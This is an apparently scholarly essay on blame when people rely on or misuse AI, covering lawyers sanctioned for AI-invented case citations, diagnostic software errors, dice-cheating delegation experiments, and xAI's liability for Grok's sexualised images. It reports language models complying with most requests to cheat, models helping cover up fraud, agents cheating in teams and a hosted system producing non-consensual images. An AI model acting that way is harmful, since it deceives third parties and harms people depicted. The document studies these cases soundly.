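The best-documented cases of careless reliance involve lawyers who cite court decisions that a text generator has made up. In an early example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research and write a response to Avianca's argument that his client had sued the airline too late. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the response. Judge Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he held that existing rules make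 lawyers gatekeepers who must ensure that their filings are accurate.

The two lawyers failed in different ways. Schwartz searched for the full text of one decision, couldn't find it and relied on it anyway. He said he had never thought ChatGPT could make up a case. LoDuca looked over the writing but read none of the decisions, because he trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years. Avianca's lawyers then reported that they could not find most of the cases, and the judge ordered LoDuca to produce them. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT for the text, and LoDuca signed a statement attaching what it gave him. LoDuca also got more time by falsely telling the court he was on vacation.

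Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, citing conscious avoidance and false statements to the court. What might have been carelessness became bad faith largely because of how they acted after the warning. Castel wrote that the record would have looked different if they had admitted the problem early. He imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the lawyers and their firm, and required them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

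In *Ayinde*, Sharp explained that a person who puts false material before a court can be in contempt if they know it is false or don't honestly believe it is true, but that negligence isn't enough. Lawyers still have a professional duty to check research done with AI against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they use it. The duty also applies when they rely on somebody else who used AI. Courts can respond with anything from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings, which carry up to two years in prison. Sharp thought criticism alone would rarely be enough.

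The court dealt with two sets of lawyers and assessed each person separately. In a homelessness claim against Haringey council, a trainee barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using generative AI for her research. The court thought that she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and denied it untruthfully, either of which would be contempt. It still decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were unanswered questions about her training. It referred her to her regulator. An earlier judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

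She had also argued that the legal principles were sound even though the citations were wrong, which her side compared to a tin with the wrong label but the right contents. The court said this missed the point. A judge relies on a cited case as evidence that the law is as the lawyer describes it, so an invented case misleads the judge even when the description is correct.

The law centre's solicitor had not checked the barrister's citations because it had never occurred to him that a barrister would cite cases that did not exist. The court accepted that he had not deliberately misled anyone. But the council had clearly told him in a letter that the cases were not real, and he had done too little about it, so the court referred him to his regulator as well. His paralegal had repeatedly asked the barrister for copies of the cases and had followed his instructions, and the court found that she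 was not at fault in any way.

The solicitor in the other case, a claim for £89.4 million, had relied on research by his client, who had used AI tools among other sources. Of the 45 citations they put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One invented decision bore the name of the judge who was dealing with the application. The court concluded that the solicitor had not known that the cases were invented, because a deliberate deception of this kind was bound to fail. It did not pursue him for contempt, but it called his failure to check "lamentable" and referred him to his regulator. The client had believed the citations too, but the court concentrated on the solicitor, whose job it was to verify them.

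Some rulings from 2026 deal with lawyers who carried on after a warning. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), Judge Failla of the federal court in New York found that 14 of the 60 cases in one lawyer's brief were invented. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and he filed more false ones after the court asked him to explain. In February she ruled that he knew, or had consciously avoided learning, that existing law did not support his arguments. She entered judgment against his client, who lost the case because of the lawyer's failings. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

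A review by another program, or by the same one, doesn't satisfy the duty to check. Sharp held that the critical safeguard is to compare the output with an authoritative source, disagreeing with an English tax tribunal's suggestion that users could reduce the danger by telling the tool not to answer if it was unsure. A lawyer can't hand the duty to other people either. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who let others use his account to file papers he had neither written nor reviewed. The judge treated signs of AI drafting in them as evidence that he had abandoned his responsibilities.

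Admitting a mistake can help a user avoid sanctions. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had breached professional rules over invented legal authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 12 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. A separate British count, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations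 Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month. These totals include only cases that somebody noticed, so they don't measure how often lawyers check their work.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis in which 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves. Courts seem to expect less of them than of lawyers. Among the rulings that Charlotin lists from 23 April to 6 May 2026, courts imposed monetary penalties in seven cases involving lawyers but in none involving self-represented people, most of whom received a warning. This fits the idea that professionals have a greater duty to check, although Legal Reader adds that courts respond to similar errors in very different ways.

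### Excuses

A hidden defect excuses a user who could not have found it with reasonable care. Suppose the office manager approves a letter offering £4,000, and a software fault changes the figure to £400 as the letter goes out. She is not to blame for the wrong price. Once the supplier has told her about the fault, however, she is in the same position as the law centre's solicitor after the council's letter. If she sends the next offer without checking the outgoing figure, she can no longer say the fault was hidden from her.

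Misleading assurances from the maker can also excuse a user, but only if it was reasonable to rely on them. Some suppliers of legal research systems made such assurances, which Magesh and colleagues questioned in the title of their article, *Hallucination Free?* Lawyers who use specialist legal products still face sanctions. Charlotin lists two decisions from 28 April 2026 in which US courts imposed penalties of $1,001 and $2,500 on lawyers who had used CoCounsel and Lexis+ Protégé. An assurance is a good reason to choose a product, so it reduces any blame for that choice, but it is a poor reason to skip a check that takes a minute. A tenant who uses the same product and has no idea how to look up a case has a stronger excuse.

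Whether users can check an AI's output depends on what they know as well as on what sources exist. The barrister in *Ayinde* may have lacked access to textbooks and subscription databases, but the court treated this as only marginal mitigation, because she could have searched the National Archives' website or gone to a law library. Sharp also describes a taxpayer who represented herself and gave a tribunal nine invented decisions that she said came from "a friend in a solicitor's office". She had never heard of the public websites where she could have looked them up. Both women had access to these websites, but it was much more reasonable to expect the barrister to use them.

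A user who cannot check a system's output may still be to blame for using the system at all. Official guidance for English judges warns that AI tools are a poor way to find new information that a person cannot verify independently. The excuse of being unable to check is therefore strongest when relying on the output was better than any alternative, as it might be for the only medic on a ship far from port, or when an employer left the user no real choice.

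### One wrong scan and three versions of the doctor

Doctors often have a harder task than lawyers, because there may be no database where they can look up the right diagnosis. Verdicchio and Perin (2022) propose in *When Doctors and AI Interact* that a "principle of confidence" should govern doctors' use of diagnostic software. People who take part in a shared activity, such as driving or surgery, may normally trust the others to do their part until there are concrete signs that something is wrong. Similarly, a doctor could normally trust the software unless she uses it outside its authorised purpose or has serious, concrete doubts about the result.

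Verdicchio and Perin admit that this assumes the software is normally reliable, which may be premature in some cases. A doctor who accepts a result without examining it may also miss the signs that should make her doubt it. The principle therefore requires the doctor to check results at least closely enough to notice those signs.

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with chest pain after a fall. A program analyses his X-ray and reports that his lungs are normal, when in fact part of one lung has collapsed. The doctor accepts the report and sends him home, where he becomes dangerously ill overnight.

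The doctor is fully to blame if she knew regulators had approved the program only for X-rays of people standing up, and that this man had been lying down. He was plainly struggling to breathe, and a specialist in the next room was free to look at the image. She didn't open the image herself because her shift was ending. She did not know the report was wrong, but she knew she had no good reason to trust it and could have checked it in minutes.

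Now suppose the program was suitable for this X-ray and had worked well in the hospital for a year. The man was breathing comfortably, but a nurse had recorded a slightly low oxygen level. The doctor glanced at the image, noticed nothing and assumed the reading was due to his smoking. She is partly to blame, because the reading was a concrete sign that called for a closer look, which would have revealed the collapse. But the sign was ambiguous and she made some effort to check, so she deserves less blame than in the first version.

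In the last version, a faulty update has smoothed the images on the doctor's screen and removed the faint line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung. The program is suitable for the X-ray, and the man's breathing and oxygen level are normal. She examines him carefully and studies the image but finds no sign of the collapse. She is excused because nothing alerted her to the defect and no check that a competent doctor would normally make would have exposed it. If the maker warns her about the update the next morning and she ignores the warning, she will not have the same excuse with her next patient.

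## How delegating to AI affects honesty and blame

The marketing manager who asked a text generator to prove that his vacuum cleaner was the quietest might never have made up the decibel readings himself. If access to the program made the difference, even a system that only follows instructions can affect how honestly its user behaves. This possibility bears on the dispute about whether tools are neutral, and researchers can test it experimentally.

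### Cheating at dice through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a common behavioural science task for measuring cheating. A participant sees a die roll, reports a number and earns one US cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The sums are tiny, but behaviour in this task predicts some real dishonesty, such as dodging fares on public transport.

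The first study randomly divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a simple program report for them. Some of these participants wrote rules stating what the program should report for each number on the die. Others trained it by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose between using the program and reporting the rolls themselves, and about half used it. The results were very similar in both studies:

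| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the program | about 75% |
| Chose the program's training data | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

In the second study, dishonest people might have been more likely to choose the program. That can't explain the results of the first study, where participants had no choice about how to report.

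The figure for the dial depends partly on how the researchers defined honesty. They counted only the "maximize accuracy" end of the dial as honest, so they classed someone who set it a single notch away as a partial cheat. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories. Relabelling the ends of the dial also made little difference.

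### Why vague instructions make cheating easier

Köbis and colleagues attribute these results to the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest, which often keeps people from telling profitable lies. A participant who writes "if the die shows one, report six" has to spell out the lie, while one who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the program. The marketing manager avoided the same discomfort by asking for proof without saying where it should come from.

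This explanation fits the large differences between the three ways of instructing the program, but it doesn't explain why many more participants cheated when they wrote rules than when they reported for themselves, even though writing rules meant stating the false numbers explicitly. The researchers had not expected this result, which suggests that delegating a task makes cheating easier even when the instruction is completely clear. They also asked participants about feelings such as guilt but found no clear pattern in the answers, so they infer the moral discomfort from behaviour. Some participants may also have assumed that the researchers wouldn't mind them using a setting called "maximize profit".

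Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that people behaved more prosocially when artificial agents played a game for them. In the game, a group must put enough money into a common fund or risk losing what its members have kept. Contributing therefore helps to protect a player's own money, whereas reporting dice rolls honestly only costs the player money.

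People can also distance themselves from selfish behaviour by delegating to another person. The same study describes an experiment in which people chose someone else to decide how much of their money to give away, and they tended to choose whoever would give the least. When Köbis and colleagues let participants pick an agent based on its past reports, participants likewise preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but they were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human.

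### Written instructions and the agents who follow them

People usually instruct chatbots in ordinary sentences, much as they would instruct an employee. In their third study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for both a human agent and a chatbot. The writers later stated which numbers they had wanted each agent to report. By this measure, about 25% of the instructions requested cheating, roughly the same share as among people who wrote explicit rules. Independent raters who read the instructions judged that 40% requested cheating.

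The researchers found no clear evidence that people requested more cheating from machines than from humans. The first two studies compared using a machine with doing the task oneself, so they can't show that people are more tempted to cheat with a machine than with a human assistant.

Humans and machines differed much more in how they responded to these requests. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's statement about the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, human agents complied with 42% of requests for full cheating. The language model GPT-4 complied with 93%. In a further test of four models, Llama 3.3 complied with 79%, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98%. Humans and machines still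 differed when the researchers gave each the instructions written for the other.

A fraudster who needs a person to write his letters has to find someone willing to help, and anyone who refuses might report him. A compliant program removes both obstacles, so more of his requests will succeed even if they are no worse than what he would ask of a person.

Explicit prohibitions made the models less likely to comply with requests to cheat. Köbis and colleagues tested a general reminder about honesty, a statement that misreporting dice rolls is dishonest, and a direct ban on misreporting them. They put each message either in the system's background instructions, which users don't normally see, or at the end of the user's own message. Every version made GPT-4 mostly honest. The other three models still complied with most requests for full cheating unless the direct ban came at the end of the user's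 message. A user who wants to cheat won't add that ban, so someone else would have to insert it and would need to know in advance which kind of cheating to forbid.

The fourth study replaced the dice with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their earnings, knowing that a 35% tax would go to the Red Cross. This time they requested slightly more cheating from machines. On average they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%. Human agents complied with 26% of the requests to declare nothing, and machine agents complied with 61%.

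Those two percentages may make the human agents look more honest than they were. The working paper by Köbis and colleagues also reports that human and machine agents who received these requests were equally likely to declare the full income, at 35%. But humans in this task more often told a smaller lie than the one requested, declaring part of the income 39% of the time, compared with 4% for machines.

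### Tests on newer models

Developers have since replaced the four models in these experiments. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models in a scenario that instructed them to protect a company's profits, even though this meant helping cover up fraud and violence. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half the trials, and seven always did. The four that resisted were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2.

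Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted helping to hide serious crimes, although it had complied with nearly every request to lie about dice. Comparing such different experiments is risky, but a model that refuses to help with a violent crime may still help with a petty lie. This matters for everyday misuse, such as putting a false figure in an advertisement, which is more like misreporting a die roll than committing murder.

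Models released at around the same time can differ greatly in how often they refuse hazardous tasks. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 59% of 49 such tasks, while GPT-5 refused 24%. GPT-5 complied only partially with another 53%, so a low refusal rate doesn't mean that users get everything they request.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) measured how often AI agents cheated while working in teams. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 45% of the time with an honest teammate and 98% with a dishonest one. These figures don't show how often the models would obey a user who told them to cheat. But they suggest that a user who states only a goal might get honest work from one model and cheating from another, perhaps without knowing which to expect.

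The tasks were too different to show whether newer models would lie about dice less often than the older ones did. But this evidence does make the 98% figure a poor guide to what a user will encounter in 2026.

### How observers assign blame

The prospect of blame is one moral deterrent to cheating, and several experiments have examined whether AI changes how people assign blame. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, gave 746 people a story about a driver approaching a junction in poor visibility while another car comes from the right. The driver's car has an AI assistant that can give warnings by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant is on in some versions and off in others, and the driver either crashes or avoids a crash. Participants rated, from −100 to 100, how far they agreed that the driver, or the assistant, was responsible.

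When there was a crash, participants rated the driver's responsibility an average of 28 points lower if the assistant was on than if it was off, and the assistant's 47 points higher. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant. When there was no crash, they rated the two about equally responsible. They gave the assistant far more credit for a good outcome than responsibility for a bad one. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. Participants described the assistant as a tool, even though they assigned it some responsibility.

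Longin and colleagues then repeated the crash story with 194 people and a warning device that did not use AI. Switching this device on did not raise its responsibility rating. The researchers conclude that people share responsibility with a tool only if it uses AI. The evidence is strong for the device's own rating, but weaker for the claim that only AI reduces the driver's responsibility, because the driver's rating also fell by 17 points in this second experiment. The main analysis did not find this fall statistically significant, but the experiment was much smaller than the first, and 17 points is not very far from the 28-point fall found there.

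Whether people blame a machine may also depend on what "responsible" means. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, distinguished eight meanings of the word in two experiments about bail, each with about 200 people. The stories used real cases from Florida, where courts had used the COMPAS program to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. In the first experiment, a judge followed advice from an AI program or another human judge. In the second, a program or a human made the decision.

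Participants blamed the AI and the human to a similar degree, and held them similarly responsible for causing the outcome and for compensating people harmed by it. But they were more likely to say that the human, rather than the AI, had the authority and skills for the task and a duty to see that it was done properly. They also expected both humans and AI programs to justify their decisions.

Participants blamed the AI and human advisers equally, but they were not very willing to blame either. Blame and liability received the lowest ratings of all the kinds of responsibility. Only the first of the two experiments was about a tool-like system, and its participants rated only the adviser, so it can't show whether a judge who follows a program's advice gets less blame than one who decides alone.

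*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closer to the problem of vague instructions. In its stories, an AI system makes money for a user by hacking into bank accounts. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, participants' blame ratings averaged 87 out of 100 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user had only told it to make money and the AI chose the method, the user's rating fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. The ratings barely changed in a third version, where the AI decided for itself to seek power and needed money to do so.

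The user's score fell by 37 points even though the accounts were hacked either way. The participants had some reason to be lenient, because making money is an innocent goal and the story didn't suggest that the user expected a crime. They might have been much harsher on a user who kept the instruction vague on purpose, so the result doesn't show that people can escape blame just by never telling an AI system how to do anything.

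Advice can also reduce punishment. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, let participants spend their own money to punish real people who had behaved selfishly. Participants punished these people less if they had been advised to be selfish, and more if they had ignored advice to be generous. Participants thought people who followed selfish advice from an AI were more responsible than those who followed it from a human, but punished both groups about equally. Following an AI's advice may therefore partly excuse selfish behavior in practice, though apparently no more than following a human's.

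### What public judgements show about responsibility

These experiments measure whom people hold responsible, and people can be wrong about who is responsible. Lima and colleagues take this distinction from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A survey can't establish that software understands reasons or can answer for its conduct, so high responsibility ratings for an AI assistant don't refute the argument that software can't be morally responsible.

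The ratings in the driving experiment warrant caution. Participants could consistently have called the assistant both a tool and responsible if they meant only that it helped cause the outcome. However, Longin and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked about blame and praise. The large effect of the outcome is hard to reconcile with moral responsibility, since the assistant was no more able to answer for its conduct when the driver avoided the crash. Some participants may have been rating how useful the assistant was.

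The driver's lower rating may be more reasonable. Participants could have assumed that an AI device is more dependable than an ordinary one, which would give the driver better grounds for trusting it. That would strengthen her excuse without making the device responsible. But the excuse would depend on whether the device was dependable or she had good reason to think so, and calling a device "AI" is not enough to establish either.

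Some people give public opinion a larger role because they think responsibility is a practice societies create for their own purposes. On that view, if most people want to hold AI systems responsible, a society might have reason to do so. Lima and colleagues discuss holding AI systems responsible alongside humans, but they note that present systems have no assets to compensate anyone with. A person wrongly jailed for months would therefore gain very little from a judgment against a program.

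Sharing blame with a program could also make things worse for victims if people are held less accountable as a result. Participants in these experiments often treated responsibility as a fixed amount to divide, although it isn't. They held the driver less responsible when the assistant was on, and Carro and Lagnado found that adding the AI's developer to the story reduced how much of the causation people assigned to the user. These findings can help predict how a jury might react, whether or not the jury would be right.

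The participants who cheated in the dice experiments are still to blame. The dial made cheating more tempting, which may be a reason to criticise whoever designs such a dial, but each participant could have set it to "maximize accuracy". Someone who chose "maximize profit" couldn't plausibly claim ignorance of what would happen, because the program couldn't change the rolls and could increase the payment only by reporting false numbers.

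Most instructions outside the laboratory are more ambiguous. A shopkeeper who tells a program to increase sales might expect better product descriptions or hope for fake reviews. An observer who sees only the instruction can't tell which, and may wrongly judge a dishonest shopkeeper as leniently as an honest one.

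## The maker's share when someone else misuses the system

A fraudster who uses a text generator to write in a bank's name is to blame for the deception. It is less clear whether the company that supplied the program is also responsible. People who hold the user alone responsible usually defend their view with the principle that one person's free act relieves everyone who contributed earlier of responsibility for the result.

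### The intervening-agent principle

According to the intervening-agent principle, someone who merely makes a wrong possible is not responsible for it if another person freely chooses to commit it. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the idea its best-known form in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They held that people tracing a harm to its cause ordinarily stop at a free, informed and deliberate human act, rather than going back to what made the act possible. On this view, if a man leaves matches on a park bench and a stranger uses them to burn down a shed, only the stranger caused the fire.

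Without a principle like this, responsibility would spread too far, perhaps to the shop that sold the arsonist his shoes. The principle also treats wrongdoers as people who make their own decisions. But it protects a supplier only if the later act was free, informed and deliberate, so a maker cannot rely on it when the user was merely careless, as the paralegal was.

It also has a limit in cases of deliberate wrongdoing. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a client's house went out to get wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and took jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the court held the decorator liable, because the point of locking a door is to keep out people who would choose to steal. Someone who ought to guard against other people's wrongdoing can't use that wrongdoing as an excuse.

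The dispute is then over whether a maker has such a duty. That misuse is foreseeable in some loose sense is not enough to create one. Any toolmaker can foresee that somebody will attack a person with a hammer, and nobody thinks that toolmakers should therefore stop selling hammers.

### Complicity

Complicity is knowingly helping or encouraging someone else to do wrong. The helper need not control the wrong or want it to happen. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), the English judge Patrick Devlin described a man who sells a gun knowing that the buyer means to commit murder with it. Devlin said the seller can still be guilty of assisting the murder even if he cares only about the money. The buyer's free choice is no defence for the seller, because complicity always requires that someone else has chosen to do wrong.

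Knowing in general that some customers are criminals is usually not enough to make a company liable for what they do. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack in Istanbul by failing to keep the Islamic State off their services. The companies knew that the group's supporters used their services but gave them no special help, and the services had little connection to that particular attack.

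A company that runs a text generator is in a similar position while it knows only that some of its users must be fraudsters. If the bank then sends it copies of the letters and identifies the account that produced them, the company risks becoming complicit in the next letters by leaving the account open. If it never read complaints that would have revealed the fraud, it is careless rather than complicit.

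### What bears on the maker's share

Many makers fall somewhere between complicit and uninvolved. Their responsibility depends on how foreseeable the misuse was, how the system's lawful uses compare with its harmful ones, what safeguards would have cost, whether the maker kept control over the system, and whether it profited from the misuse.

Misuse can be more or less foreseeable. Before releasing a text generator, its maker can predict that people will use it for fraud, but not which people or how. After fifty complaints about fraudulent letters in the same bank's name, the maker can predict the next letter quite precisely. A maker that never looks for likely misuse can't excuse itself by saying it foresaw none.

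Two US Supreme Court copyright decisions show how a product's lawful uses affect its maker's liability for misuse. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Court held that Sony could sell video recorders even though some people used them to copy films illegally, because the recorders had substantial lawful uses. The companies in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) distributed file-sharing software that also had lawful uses, but they had promoted it for copying music and films illegally. They also hadn't tried to filter out copyrighted material, and their advertising income rose as people used the software more. The Court said that neither the missing filter nor the advertising income would have been enough alone, but both supported the conclusion that the companies intended the illegal copying.

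Grokster's income mattered because it gave the companies a motive to ignore the copying. Someone can profit from wrongdoing without being to blame, as a locksmith does in a town with many burglaries. The profit becomes a problem when that person could have stopped the wrong and had a financial reason not to.

A safeguard can burden lawful users as well as cost the maker money. A check that blocks requests to imitate a named bank might cost the maker very little, but it would also stop the bank's own staff from drafting letters to customers. The maker might solve this by verifying business accounts, which costs more. The maker has less excuse for leaving out an available safeguard the cheaper it is and the less it obstructs lawful use.

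### A hammer, a downloadable model and a hosted service

The maker's continuing control varies most between products. A company can publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. Or it can host the model on its own computers and let users send requests over the internet.

| | Hammer | Downloadable model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
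| What the maker can see of the misuse | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone reports it | Requests and outputs |
| Safeguards before release | Few that would not spoil the tool | Removing harmful training data, training the model to refuse | The same, plus filters around the model |
| Measures after release | A recall, which users can ignore | A safer new version, though old copies remain | New filters, changes to the model, closing accounts |
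| How a user gets round the safeguards | There are hardly any | Modifying a copy | Rewording requests, opening new accounts |

A toolmaker who sells a hammer to an ordinary customer usually shares no responsibility if someone later uses it in an attack. The maker could not have known about the attack, or made the hammer safer without making it worse at driving nails.

Someone who publishes a downloadable model loses control of each copy, as a toolmaker does. The publisher's position differs because the publisher chose what the model learned and whether to release it, knowing that the copies could never be recalled. Losing control is a good excuse for failing to stop a particular fraud a year later, but it is also a reason to take more care before release, just as the driver with epilepsy had reason to take care before setting out.

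A company that hosts a model contributes each time someone misuses it, because the company's own computers carry out the request. The company is more like a workshop that does jobs for customers than a shop that once sold them a hammer. A workshop can't investigate every customer, but it can refuse a plainly criminal order.

### Grok and the comparison with a pen

All of these considerations arose in a dispute about Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI that is integrated into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, and it produced sexualised images without those people's consent. Some of the images were of children. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, cites an estimate of about 6,700 images an hour. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*,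 puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

Some of Grok's defenders said that blaming it for the images was like blaming a pen for what somebody writes. X's safety team announced that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Salvaggio observes that the company's response implied that Grok was a neutral tool and that its users were responsible.

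Users who made the images deliberately are certainly to blame. But Grok's maker received each request, generated the picture on its own computers and published it on its own network. A pen-maker, by contrast, doesn't see what its customers write and can't stop them from writing it. Salvaggio also points out that Photoshop doesn't automatically post its users' pictures online.

Salvaggio also describes four points at which a company influences what an image generator produces. The company selects the training data. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. It may rewrite the user's request before the model processes it, often without the user knowing. It can also run image recognition on the result and withhold a picture that breaks the rules. Grok already used some check of this kind to put a warning over explicit images, so the company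 could have withheld at least the pictures that the check caught.

This is good evidence that xAI could have prevented many of the images, but weaker evidence for Salvaggio's further suggestion that undressing people was the system's purpose. A company may leave out a safeguard because it wants the harmful result, wants to launch quickly, or has not thought about the problem. The missing safeguard is compatible with all three reasons, and they can justify different degrees of blame.

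Other evidence suggests at least carelessness. According to Vergnolle, internal documents indicate that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, though Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service, but X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports. In one, it classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

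On 14 January 2026, xAI restricted image editing and blocked users from generating images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's AI subsidiary rejects liability in UK lawmaker’s lawsuit* reports that Reuters tested Grok in early February and still obtained sexualised images, even after telling it that the subjects did not consent. So xAI could change some of what Grok produced within weeks, but either the changes were inadequate or an adequate filter was harder to build than critics assumed. Such difficulty would excuse the failures in February better than it would excuse having so little protection in December.

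The same article reports that Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, sued in London over images of her that users had made with Grok. In its defence of 29 October, the company, now called SpaceXSI, argues among other things that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts" and that reasonable viewers would recognise the images it left online as fictitious. Asato replies that the company rewrote users' requests to add graphic details and published the results from an account it controls.

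If Asato is right about the rewriting, the pen comparison also fails because the company's software supplied details that users had not asked for when they chose to sexualise somebody's photograph. The intervening-agent principle can at most transfer responsibility for what the intervening person freely chose, which would not include those details.

### The case for punishing misuse and leaving the technology alone

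Many people accept that makers sometimes behave badly but think the law should concentrate on those who misuse AI. Their best argument is that users know what they intend to do, while the maker can't tell from the wording of a request alone. A fraudster, a bank clerk and a trainer who teaches staff to spot fraud might all ask for the same letter. A rule about the program would affect all three, whereas a rule against fraud applies only to the fraudster.

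The computer scientist Andrew Ng made a similar point in 2024 against a California AI safety bill. He argued that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and that lawmakers should regulate the bomb instead of the motor. A motor manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will build a weapon with its product, and the developer of a general-purpose model is in much the same position.

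Safeguards also burden people who have done nothing wrong. A filter strict enough to stop most sexualised images may reject a surgeon's illustration or a painter's nude. Laws can make this worse if they lead companies to block anything doubtful. In Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), the journalist Mike Masnick has little sympathy for Musk or AI "nudify" services, but he makes a similar objection to a Minnesota law against such services, arguing that it is not narrowly tailored to its target.

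People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, so a company that examines everyone's conversations to find a few criminals intrudes on the privacy of all its users. It may also report an innocent person to the police by mistake.

The position has powerful supporters. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, has campaigned for laws that target harmful uses instead of model development. xAI similarly says that users must face the consequences. It also sued to block Minnesota's law, and the US Justice Department intervened on its side. A federal judge refused to block the law on 4 September 2026, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). However, Masnick's criticism and the Justice Department's support concern one statute, and neither is thereby committed to the view that makers should never have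 to prevent misuse.

The argument about knowledge is convincing when a request is ambiguous, but much less so when the purpose is clear from the request, as when a user uploads a stranger's photograph, says the stranger has not agreed and asks for a sexualised version. The motor comparison also suits a downloadable model better than a hosted one, because a motor manufacturer doesn't help to assemble each bomb, while a company that hosts a model runs it for every request.

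The privacy argument is a problem for people who would rely on punishment. Punishing those who misuse a hosted service means identifying them, which usually requires records of what users asked for. A filter that refuses a request and keeps no record of it may be less intrusive than a system for tracing offenders. Anyone who opposes both filters and monitoring needs to explain how the authorities would catch enough offenders for punishment to work.

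### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could most cheaply have prevented the harm. His approach compares the precautions that different people could take, whereas Learned Hand's formula assesses one person's precaution.

Suppose that people misuse an image service 1,000 times a year and each incident does €2,000 of harm, a total of €2 million. The maker could install a filter for €200,000 that prevents 90% of incidents. These are invented figures, and no price fully captures what such images do to someone. The saving would be:

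900 × €2,000 − €200,000 = €1.6 million

Instead of installing the filter, the authorities could trace each of the 1,000 users at €5,000 each. That would cost €5 million, more than twice the harm, and the harm would already have happened.

The filter will also block some lawful requests. If users send 10 million of these a year and the filter wrongly blocks 0.5%, that makes 50,000 wrong refusals. If each costs the user €4 in lost time, the total is €200,000, which reduces the annual saving to €1.4 million. At an error rate of 5%, wrong refusals would cost €2 million and the filter would cause a net loss. The case for a filter therefore depends heavily on its accuracy, as supporters of lighter regulation rightly emphasise.

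They could also object that the calculation for tracing ignores deterrence. If nearly everyone expected to be caught, and this deterred 90% of offenders, only 100 users would remain to trace. Tracing them would cost €500,000, and they would do €200,000 of harm. The total of €700,000 would be only slightly more than the €600,000 for the filter, the harm it fails to prevent and its wrong refusals. But this depends on offenders believing that the authorities will catch almost all of them. If they don't believe it, tracing becomes very expensive again.

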